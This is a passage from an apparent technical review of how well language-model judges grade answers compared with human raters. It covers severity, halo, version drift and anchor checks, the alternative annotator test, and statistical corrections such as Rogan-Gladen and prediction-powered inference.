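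Graders of German law exams disagree similarly. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of German legal reasoning, describes an earlier study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. The highest and lowest marks for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18 where 4 is a pass.

Nagl and colleagues collected three blind reviews for each of 45 solutions, which came from people working alone, people using AI, and models. The reviewers' highest and lowest scores for a solution differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, gave almost exactly the same average score as the reviewers. Its scores for individual solutions correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' averages and typically differed from them by 10.8 points. Its agreement with the reviewers on whether a solution passed had a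 kappa of 0.60.

The judge falls within the range of human disagreement, as the researchers conclude, but that range is so wide that an inaccurate grader could fall within it too. The lack of overall bias is more reassuring, because it means the judge could estimate the average quality of a large set of solutions like these quite well, even though a student would have good reason to dispute an individual mark.

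### A test for replacing a human rater

Researchers still need some way to decide whether a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that the usual measures come with no agreed pass mark. Their test asks whether the judge represents a group of raters at least as well as one of its own members does:

1. Set one rater aside. For each answer, measure how closely that rater's grade matches the grades of the remaining raters, and do the same for the judge's grade.
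2. Calculate $\rho_J$, the share of answers on which the judge does at least as well as the excluded rater, and $\rho_H$, the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. A tie counts towards both.
3. The judge beats that rater if $\rho_J$ is greater than $\rho_H - \varepsilon$ by a statistically significant margin.
4. Repeat this for every rater. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

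The allowance $\varepsilon$ accounts for the judge being cheaper and taking less effort than human raters, but it also lets a judge pass when it is worse than they are. With an allowance of 0.15, which Nagl and colleagues used for skilled raters, a judge could pass with $\rho_J = 0.80$ and $\rho_H = 0.90$, given enough data. That may be acceptable for sorting customer reviews but not for checking medical advice. Whoever chooses the allowance has to decide how much harm is acceptable, because that can't be determined statistically.

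The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 answers. Calderon and colleagues tried it on ten datasets with six models, and at least one model passed on nine of them.

The main strength of excluding one rater is that the judge and that rater are compared with the same target. Many comparisons give the judge an easier one. For task quality, Mukherjee and colleagues found that a judge's correlation was 0.418 with a single person but 0.519 with the average of three people, because averaging removes some of the individual raters' noise. The correlation between two people was 0.474. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 would make the judge look better than a person, but the like-for-like figure is 0.418, which is lower than 0.474.

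The same problem may affect *Legal Research Bench*. Its three judges had kappas of 0.708 to 0.726 with the attorneys' majority, compared with 0.644 for the attorneys, and Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the judges meet or exceed the human baseline. But the paper describes the attorneys' figure in one place as agreement between pairs of attorneys and in another as agreement with the majority. If it is agreement between pairs, the attorneys' 83.4% raw agreement implies that each of them matched the majority about 92% of the time, more often than any of the judges did.

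Because the majority includes each attorney's own vote, a fair comparison would leave one attorney out, as the replacement test does. The judge's advantage also disappears when the criteria are combined into one pass or fail for the whole answer. Graded that way, GPT-5.4 matched the majority on 86.7% of answers, against a human baseline of 87.9%, which is effectively a tie with only 45 answers.

Nagl and colleagues ran the replacement test on six judges. For solutions written by people, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat three of the five reviewers and passed, while the other four judges failed. For model-written solutions, GPT-5.4 mini beat none of the reviewers, and the other judges also did worse than they had on the human-written ones. This is a problem because the benchmark's main purpose is to grade models.

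Neither result is firm, because each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 solutions, far fewer than the test requires. The confidence interval for the share of reviewers that GPT-5.4 mini beats on human-written work runs from 15% to 95%. The failures are also uncertain, because the test assumes that a judge is inadequate unless there is enough evidence otherwise, and a small sample rarely provides it. The judge's correlation with the reviewers was also lower on model-written solutions (0.64) than on human-written ones (0.76), which suggests that at least part of the decline is real.

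*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to the common case where different people have graded different answers. It tests whether a panel that includes the judge agrees internally about as well as an all-human panel. Around 100 answers are often enough. The paper notes two limits that also apply to the original test. A test that uses human raters as its standard can't detect errors that the judge shares with them. And if the raters barely agree, a judge can pass even though nobody's labels contain much useful information.

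### What counts as the correct grade

A judge that matches the majority more often than individual raters do is good at predicting the group's verdict. Whether this makes it a better grader depends on why the raters disagree. Suppose three lawyers check whether an answer gives the date as 2 April, and one of them misreads it. The other two outvote the mistake, so a judge that reliably sides with the majority will be more accurate than the average lawyer. If the lawyers disagree about whether an argument is persuasive, the one in the minority may not have made a mistake, so siding with the majority only shows that the judge holds the more common opinion.

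Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a grading task indeterminate if some answers have more than one reasonable grade. The usual way of collecting labels hides this, because each rater has to choose a single option. Suppose that the judge and every human rater would accept either a pass or a fail for the answer "contact the landlord". If the raters choose a pass when in doubt and the judge chooses a fail, their recorded agreement on this answer is zero, even though they accept the same grades. A judge that accepted only a pass would have perfect recorded agreement with the raters, even though they would also accept a fail.

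The remedy is to let raters select every option they consider reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option. This can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate whether online comments were toxic. The judge chosen by the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. That figure depends on some modelling, because existing datasets generally record only one choice per rater and the researchers had to estimate which other options people would have accepted.

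A benchmark's designers then have to decide whether to settle disagreements or preserve them. Settling them makes sense if the cause is missing information, as it seems to be for some of the doctors' disagreements, because the designers can add the context and collect new grades. It also makes sense if someone has the authority to set the standard. For example, an exam board can rule that a text message doesn't count as a written demand and put this in the rubric.

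For other criteria, it is usually better to keep the individual grades and test whether the judge can predict how they split. A majority label is the same for an answer that 51% of experts would pass and one that all of them would pass. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no decision can still apply a cutoff to the individual grades later. The dataset of online comments counts a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters say so, but a more cautious website could set the cutoff at 20%. Guerdan and colleagues note that choosing the cutoff is a policy decision.

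Showing how opinion divides on a reply requires more raters than the two doctors HealthBench usually has per case. Two randomly chosen doctors will disagree 18% of the time if one doctor in ten would fail the reply, and 50% of the time if half would. When two doctors disagree about a reply, nobody can tell from their grades alone whether one of them holds an unusual view or the profession is divided.

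## Strictness, halo and changes between model versions

Differences in leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in the HealthBench doctors' grades. They can explain much more of the variation among models that grade essays, and a model's standard can change suddenly when its developer releases a new version. Exam boards have long dealt with similar problems in human examiners and have names for them. Severity is a steady tendency to mark low. Halo is a general impression that influences separate sub-scores. Consistency is how closely a second marking of the same script matches the first, and drift is a change in the standard over time.

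Sunkavalli measured all four in language models in August 2026. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting data. The only timestamp on that plan comes from Sunkavalli's own records, but the paper reports failed predictions as prominently as successful ones.

### Every judge, every essay, three times

In ordinary exam marking, each examiner sees only a share of the scripts. If one examiner's average is low, the examiner may be strict or the scripts may have been weak, and separating the two requires a statistical model. Sunkavalli avoided this problem with a crossed design, in which all twelve judges scored every Portuguese essay three times. Since every judge saw the same essays, any difference between their averages must come from the judges.

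The rubric comes from Brazil's national secondary-school exam and awards up to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five skills. A judge's total score for an essay has four parts:

$$x_{ejr} = q_e + b_j + d_{ej} + \varepsilon_{ejr}$$

Here $q_e$ is the level the judges as a group assign to essay $e$, $b_j$ is judge $j$'s overall severity, $d_{ej}$ is that judge's particular opinion of that essay, and $\varepsilon_{ejr}$ is whatever changes from one reading $r$ to the next. Sunkavalli's variance estimates imply standard deviations of 117 points for differences between essays on the same topic, 64 for severity, 59 for particular opinions and 43 for repeated readings.

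The panel had no models from OpenAI or Google. The judges also had to return only scores, and judges that reason before scoring may behave differently.

### Strictness that a correlation can't detect

On average, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below. The gap between the two judges is more than one 40-point step on each of the five skills. Yet their correlations with the human scores were almost identical, at 0.50 and 0.53, and the correlations for all twelve judges were between 0.47 and 0.56.

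This is possible because a constant offset does not change a correlation. A judge that took another 100 points off every essay would have the same correlation with human raters, but many more students would fail.

The human scores for these essays are a weak reference. They came from websites that correct practice essays, and the dataset gives one set of scores per essay with no information about who awarded it. The judges may therefore seem strict partly because the websites were generous. However, the spread between judges doesn't depend on the human scores. Two trained raters marked each English essay, and all eleven judges that scored those essays were still stricter than the raters on all four sets.

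A judge's strictness can change with the task. Llama 3.3, the only lenient judge in Portuguese, was slightly stricter than Sonnet 4.6 in English. Rewording the rubric barely changed the judges' order of strictness in Portuguese (a Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed it considerably in English (0.56). An offset measured on one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

Newer judges are often strict too. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of judges and cheaper classifiers, all three fast judges scored lower on average than people on six of the seven datasets with graded levels. The raters had worked from each dataset's original instructions and the judges from the researchers' versions, so conventions missing from those versions could explain part of the gap. Judges can also be lenient. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026), three judges marked 200 short answers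 to questions about medical images. The human annotator accepted 52.5% of the answers, GPT-5 mini 50.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 59.5%.

Strictness may also vary with the quality of the work. Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Much of this could be regression to the mean, because an essay with a very high human score has often had a generous marker, and almost any second marker would score it lower. To test for this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scores towards the middle on two of the four sets, but not on a third, and on the fourth they spread the scores out. Shifting every score by the same amount can't correct compression where it occurs.

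Strictness didn't demonstrably affect which judges looked best. Sunkavalli corrected for each judge's strictness and ranked the judges again by their agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa. Some judges with adjacent ranks swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and random corrections could produce reversals of up to about 0.107. The test could therefore have missed small effects. The result gives a team no reason to think that differences in strictness will distort its choice of judge, but the judge it chooses may still fail far too many students.

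### Grading the same answer again

Averaging repeated grades reduces only the last part of the score, $\varepsilon$. With three readings, its typical size falls from 43 points to 25, while the judge's severity and its particular opinion of the essay stay the same. The usual measure of consistency, called dependability, ignores both:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}/k}$$

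where $k$ is the number of readings and the two variances describe differences between essays and between repeats. Nine of the twelve judges reached 0.80 with one reading and the other three with two. But a judge that took exactly 189 points off every essay would have a perfect dependability of 1.

Accuracy was harder to achieve. Sunkavalli found that on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's typical error was larger than the typical difference between the two trained raters.

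Much of the variation between repeated readings came from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Lowering it to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variance, depending on the judge. Average strictness moved by no more than 9 points, so lowering the temperature isn't a way to correct an overly strict judge.

Small random changes can also look like effects of the prompt. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini regrade 200 medical answers with a shorter rubric and a longer one, which changed 4.0% and 6.0% of its pass-or-fail labels, respectively. Rerunning the original rubric changed 5.5%. With 200 answers, the interval around that figure runs from 2.8% to 9.6%, so the study can't separate the effect of rewording from ordinary variation. Wording can still matter, as it clearly did for the English essays. Anyone testing a new prompt should rerun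 the old one too, which Kim and colleagues did when they reversed the scale.

GPT-5 mini's agreement with the annotator also fell, from 96.5% for its original labels to 93.0% in the rerun. Questions with several levels leave more room for change. In a spot check by Rao and Callison-Burch, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 decisions, or 87%.

### Do judges have more halo than people?

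Good writers tend to be good at several things, so high marks for both grammar and argument may be accurate, and a test for halo has to allow for this. Sunkavalli estimated the sub-scores each essay should receive, given its overall level, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of each skill, then measured halo as the correlation between skills in how far the actual sub-scores differed from those estimates. The correlation is high if a judge that gives an essay more than expected for grammar also tends to give it more than expected for argument.

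In the preregistered comparison, the judges' average was 0.26 on the Portuguese essays, against 0.15 for trained raters on two sets of English essays. This narrowly exceeded the margin set in advance, but the essays, languages and rubrics all differed. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same qualities of the same English essays as the raters, the result reversed:

| English essays | Median judge | Two trained raters |
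|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more affected human rater on either set, so there is no credible evidence that judges are more prone to it than trained people.

It would also be premature to conclude that the judges are better, because the same raters had values between 0 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the judges. One likely reason the values rose in the joint analysis is that eleven judges outnumber two raters, so the expected sub-scores mostly reflect the judges' view of each essay. A rater who likes an essay more than the judges do will exceed those expectations on every quality, which looks like halo. Sunkavalli also ran the second comparison only after seeing the result of the first, and considers the question open.

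Halo can still make a student's sub-scores less informative, whether or not human raters show it too. In a test of six cheap judges on 125 essays, scoring each skill in a separate request roughly halved median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16, though one judge didn't improve.

A judge with less halo may not agree better with people. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve judges compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, including truthfulness and naturalness. Judging each criterion in a separate request lowered agreement with people (macro F1) by 0.2 points when the judges gave only verdicts and by 3.0 points when they also wrote rationales. Each annotator assessed all five criteria for a pair in one sitting, so the human labels may contain some halo too. If so, a judge with the same tendency would match them better.

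### When a new version replaces the old one

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays. The average score moved in every pair, by more than chance could explain:

| Change of model | Shift in average score | Weighted kappa with people | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
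| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

A school that checked only the correlation would have approved the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. Its students' writing scores would then have fallen by 133 points, even if the students wrote as well as before.

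Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that strictness would shift while kappa stayed the same. A team can therefore use kappa to detect that something has changed, but not to tell whether the new judge is stricter or more lenient.

All twelve judges ran on Amazon's Bedrock platform, so some of the shifts could come from the software that serves the models rather than from the models themselves. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, removed this uncertainty by using fixed copies of open-weight models. They had three pairs of older and newer models score machine learning research proposals and found three kinds of change.

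Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, at every level of quality. Having each new version rescore a fixed set of items, called anchors, can correct most of such a shift in the average score. It can't recover the old scores of individual proposals, because a straight-line conversion explained less than 8% of the variation in how much scores changed.

Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. A single offset can't correct both changes, so Zhang and Yang recommend either rescoring everything with the new model or keeping the old one.

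Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote explanations specific to each proposal, and when the researchers asked it to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. But it failed to turn that assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the model's scores for computer code weren't uniform in this way. Zhang and Yang advise against using the new judge in a case like this.

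Each of the three changes also altered which proposals made the top 30%. Between 37% and 59% of the selection changed, which was 12 to 35 percentage points more than when the same version scored the proposals twice.

The study also contradicts the common belief that newer judges are stricter. Qwen became more lenient, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4.

### Anchor essays and monitors

Sunkavalli tested several remedies after the main study, so these results were not preregistered. The simplest is to have people grade some anchor essays, measure the judge's average offset on them, and subtract it from later scores. Without correction, the judges' typical error (root mean square) on other Portuguese essays was 191 points. It fell to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The first 10 anchors provide most of the benefit because they are enough to estimate one average. The remaining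 error consists largely of disagreements about particular essays, including mistakes in the human scores.

With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged by the human scores. With 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, a large improvement that still left about one decision in four wrong. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass/fail decisions alone.

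Checking whether a new version has shifted takes less work and no human grades. The old and new versions score the same 20 essays, and a statistical test checks whether the average difference is zero. Because each essay is compared with itself, differences in quality between essays cancel out. This test had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest, 19 points, took about 100 essays. A team that stores the old scores can run the test even after the provider withdraws the old model.

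A test of averages could miss the problems that Zhang and Yang found with Gemma and Mistral. Before using a new judge, they propose checking it with about 200 gradings of anchor items, first for whether it still separates good work from bad, then for whether its ranking of the work has changed, and last for whether its average has moved. They chose the thresholds after seeing most of their data, although the procedure gave sensible diagnoses on two later pairs of models. The anchors also have to resemble the real work. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on the larger set of proposals.

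When a company monitors a live product, a falling score can mean a worse product or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the current judge keep rescoring a fixed set of human-labelled answers. Changes in the product can't affect those answers, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed.

The monitor also has to account for repeated testing. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of Li's simulated runs with no change. Li's alternative requires stronger evidence before raising an alarm, and its false-alarm rate was 3%. It detected a real change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs when it used 200 anchors and rescored one for every five live answers. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every twenty live answers, it detected the change in only 4 runs.

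Li's monitor needs more anchors than Sunkavalli's paired test, partly because it has to detect a change that could happen at any time, and partly because it compares each new score with an average baseline instead of the same answer's old score. The paired test is therefore the better choice when a provider announces a new version, since it needs fewer anchors, while continuous monitoring is meant for unannounced changes.

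## Correcting a judge's scores with a small set of human labels

Sunkavalli corrected essay scores by subtracting a judge's average offset on a few anchor essays. A pass rate needs a different correction, because its error depends on the share of answers that are good. A judge that passes too many bad answers inflates a weak model's pass rate far more than a strong model's. All the methods for correcting this treat the human label as the right grade, which is a simplification where experts disagree.

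### From the raw pass rate to the true one

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If it grades 1,000 answers from a model, 500 of them good, it passes 450 good answers and 150 bad ones. The model's score is then 60%, although its true accuracy is 50%.

With $\theta$ for the true accuracy, $q_1$ for sensitivity and $q_0$ for specificity, the expected raw pass rate $p$ is

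$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The judge supplies $p$, and a calibration set supplies estimates of $q_1$ and $q_0$. That leaves one unknown, so the equation can be solved for it:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, this is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language model judges and worked out confidence intervals for the result.

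The same judge can be too generous to one model and too harsh on another. It would score a model with a true accuracy of 90% at only 84%. Its two kinds of error cancel out at a true accuracy of 75%, so it pushes every model's score towards that figure.

The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. Rearranging the first equation shows what it does:

$$p = (1-q_0) + J\theta$$

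Here J is 0.6. A model with no good answers would score 30%, and each point of true accuracy adds 0.6 points to the raw score. Two models with true accuracies of 50% and 60% would score 60% and 66%, so the judge shrinks a real difference of 10 points to 6. A perfect judge has a J of 1, while a judge with a J of 0 passes good and bad answers equally often, so no formula can recover true accuracy from its scores. J can be low even when raw agreement is high. The judge that agreed with a human rater on 88 of 100 answers in the first section's table had a J of only 0.33.

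Dividing by J restores the real difference between the models but magnifies errors in the raw pass rate, so an error of 3 points becomes one of 5. The formula can also return impossible values. If this judge happened to pass 25% of a small batch, the corrected accuracy would be −8%. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 100%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of $m$ answers from the set that the judge has graded. The method then takes the judge's overall pass rate and subtracts the amount by which the judge overrated the labelled answers:

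$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat Y_j - Y_j\right)$$

$\hat Y_j$ is the judge's verdict on labelled answer $j$ and $Y_j$ is the human rater's. Each is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

A later version, PPI++, adds a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar Y + \lambda\left(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{lab}}\right)$$

This starts from $\bar Y$, the share of labelled answers that people passed. It uses the judge only to check whether the labelled answers were unusually easy or hard, by comparing the judge's pass rate on the rest of the answers, $\hat p$, with its pass rate on the labelled ones, $\hat p_{\text{lab}}$. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. When the judge has graded a very large number of answers, the best weight is

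$$\lambda^* = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)J}{p(1-p)}$$

which is 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.24 = 0.625 for the example judge.

Suppose people label 200 answers and find 106 good ones. The judge passes 96 of the good answers and 32 of the 94 bad ones, which is 64% of the sample. It passes 60% of the full set, so the sample was probably a little easier than the full set. The human labels alone give an estimate of 53% good answers. PPI subtracts the judge's 11-point overestimate on the sample (64 − 53) from 60% and gets 49%. PPI++ adjusts the human figure by 0.625 × (60 − 64) points and gets 50.5%. The Rogan-Gladen formula, with the judge's sensitivity and specificity calculated from the same 200 answers, gives 46%.

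### When a correction is worse than no judge

Another sample could have favoured a different method, so the typical error matters more. Lee and colleagues give a variance formula for the Rogan-Gladen estimate, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for all three corrections. With 200 random labels, about half of them for good answers, and a very large set of judged answers, the results are:

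| Method | Variance of the estimate | Approximate 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | (0.25 × 0.21/100 + 0.25 × 0.09/100) / 0.36 = 0.00208 | ±8.9 |
| Human labels alone | 0.25/200 = 0.00125 | ±6.9 |
| PPI | 0.19/200 = 0.00095 | ±6.0 |
| PPI++ | 0.156/200 = 0.00078 | ±5.5 |

The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. A team that used its 200 labels for the Rogan-Gladen correction would get a less precise estimate than if it had ignored the judge and averaged the labels.

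The Rogan-Gladen formula uses the human labels only to estimate how often the judge errs. But 200 random labels also give a direct estimate of how many answers are good, which PPI and PPI++ use as well.

A single number decides how much a judge helps. This is $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{J^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)}$$

The squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels, $\rho^2$, is 0.375 for the example judge. When the judged set is very large, the variance of PPI++ is $1-\rho^2$ times that of the human labels alone, and the variance of Rogan-Gladen is $(1-\rho^2)/\rho^2$ times that. Rogan-Gladen therefore has lower variance than the human labels alone only if $\rho^2$ is above one half. At a true accuracy of 50%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 0.85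 to meet this threshold. When 90% of the answers are good, even a judge with 0.9 for both doesn't meet it.

Many current judges fall short. Lee and colleagues tested seven on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two anonymous models' answers. None qualified, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini qualified. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. A Rogan-Gladen correction needed fewer labels than direct human grading in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images. Both results relied on assumptions that favoured the judges, such as unlimited free verdicts.

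In one of the pairings, Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet calibrating it would take four times as many labels as grading GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been right almost as often. These results are evidence against the Rogan-Gladen formula more than against the judges, because Choi and colleagues didn't test PPI++, which can give a poor judge a weight near 0.

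In theory, PPI++ therefore never does worse than the human labels alone, but it has to estimate the weight from those same labels, which adds error. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of judges that rate occupational work, confidence intervals for the average rating were 1% to 10% wider when a judge's scores were added to the human labels, even with a tuned weight. The judges in that study predicted the human ratings no better than a simple program based only on which words an answer contained. There is a limit to how many labels even a good judge can save, and it is strictest when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades.

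### Choosing which answers to label

PPI assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample. If people label the answers that look most doubtful, the judge's errors will be larger there than elsewhere, and the correction will be too large. The labels must also be separate from any used to improve the judge's prompt. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even reading a few disagreements and adjusting the prompt counts as tuning. The judge will then look better on those answers than on new ones, and the correction will be too small.

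Within these limits, a team can still improve on a simple random sample, for example by grouping the answers by the judge's verdict and labelling the same share of each group. In the running example, the team would label 120 of the answers the judge passed and 80 of those it failed. People would find about 75% of the passed answers and 12.5% of the failed ones to be good, and the weighted average is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%. The margin is ±5.5 points, the same as for PPI++, without a correction formula. Both methods use the judge to remove the error that comes from drawing too many easy or hard answers by chance, though PPI++ does so after the labelling rather than before.

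A team that has already grouped its answers by the judge's score has little to gain from a correction. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using datasets where every item already had a human label and revealing only the labels each method selected. They grouped items into ten bands by the judge's score, labelled a quarter of the items in proportion to the size of each band, and averaged the human labels. Adding the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27% in their main tests. They recommend starting with the plain weighted average, which is also much easier to explain.

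How the labels are divided among groups of answers affects the error. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits with 200 labels. The typical error was 2.46 points when labels were allocated in proportion to group size, but 4.56 points when each group received the same number. Simple random sampling would have given about 2.8 points. The equal split was worse than no grouping because most answers fell into a few large groups, which it sampled too thinly.

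Liu and colleagues found that collecting fewer human labels for groups where the judge seems confident sometimes helped a lot, but it raised the error when people disagreed about answers the judge had scored confidently. A small pilot round of labels can instead show where human grades vary most. A cautious version of this pilot approach reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On human preference data, it helped in only one of eight tests.

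More elaborate methods decide case by case whether a human label is worth buying. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) describes one that weighs the price of a human rating against that of a cheap automatic one. A fair test compares such a method with the simple grouped average. Liu and colleagues adapted another method of this type and found that it beat random labelling for 18 of the 19 systems, but the grouped average for only 4.

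The Rogan-Gladen correction also requires deciding how many of the labelled answers should be good and how many bad. Lee and colleagues propose labelling 10 of each in a pilot, then adding labels for whichever error rate contributes more uncertainty. In the running example, the ideal split is about 79 good answers and 121 bad ones, which only narrows the margin from 8.9 points to 8.8. The gain is larger when good answers greatly outnumber bad ones, but then someone has to read many good answers to find enough bad ones.

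### How many labels are enough

The number of labels a team needs depends on the margin of error it will accept. With the example judge and PPI++, a margin of 5 points takes about 240 labels and a margin of 3 points takes about 670. Without the judge, the same margins take about 380 and 1,070 labels.

Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 for each model or condition. The 15-label minimum comes partly from simulations, in which false alarms were hardest to control at around that number. Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In the running example, PPI++ would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points with 15 labels and 14 points with 30, which could be enough to identify a disastrous product but not to separate two similar models.

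To help teams decide whether a judge is worth using, Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative without the judge:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)}$$

$N$ is the total number of answers. With the example judge, 200 labels are worth 320 if the judge grades a huge set, but only 286 if there are 1,000 answers. Arawjo's rule of thumb is to aim for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 (a kappa of roughly 0.6) and to drop the judge if it is below 0.2 (a kappa of roughly 0.43). The example judge, at 0.375, falls just short of the target. Even a judge that meets the target may not be worth using in a small study. With 30 labels and 300 answers, a $\rho^2$ of 0.4 is worth about 17 extra labels, which a person could often produce in an afternoon.

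Small samples can also make the interval far too narrow. If the judge and the human rater agree on all 30 labelled answers, for example, PPI treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers to the labelled set, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, and disclosing this in the report.

When labels are scarce, it can help to rule out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this with constrained maximum likelihood. The method finds the true accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that make all the human labels and judge verdicts most probable, while keeping sensitivity and specificity within limits calculated from the labelled answers. For example, if the judge passed 27 of 30 good answers, its sensitivity would have to lie within a 75% interval, from about 0.81 to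 0.94.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the limits reduced the squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, about the same effect as having 10% more labels. A version that set separate limits for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few labels, as expected, because the method accepts a small bias in return for less random error. With more labels, the random error shrinks anyway, but a bias from wrong limits can remain. The theory covers only fixed values for the error rates. In the practical version, the limits come from the same labels as the final estimate, and the evidence for that version is experimental.

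### When the calibration set differs from the test set

Labels are expensive, so teams like to reuse old ones, and the Rogan-Gladen formula has an advantage when they do. Suppose 75% of the answers in an old calibration set were good, but only 50% of the new ones are. The example judge would have passed 75% of the old answers, the same share as people did, because its errors happen to cancel out at that level. PPI would therefore make no correction and leave the new score at 60%. PPI++ would adjust the old human figure of 75% to 66%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 50%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Simulations by Lee and colleagues show the same pattern.

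Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proves that PPI++ can handle this kind of change only with a weight of 1/J. In the example, that weight is 1.67, which gives the correct estimate, 75 + 1.67 × (60 − 75) ≈ 50. With this weight, however, the formula is identical to Rogan-Gladen and has the same wide margin, so a team that reuses old labels loses the precision of PPI++.

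The freedom also depends on the judge making the same kinds of errors on the new answers. If its sensitivity differs from the old value by $\Delta q_1$ and its specificity by $\Delta q_0$, the corrected accuracy will be wrong by

$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J}$$

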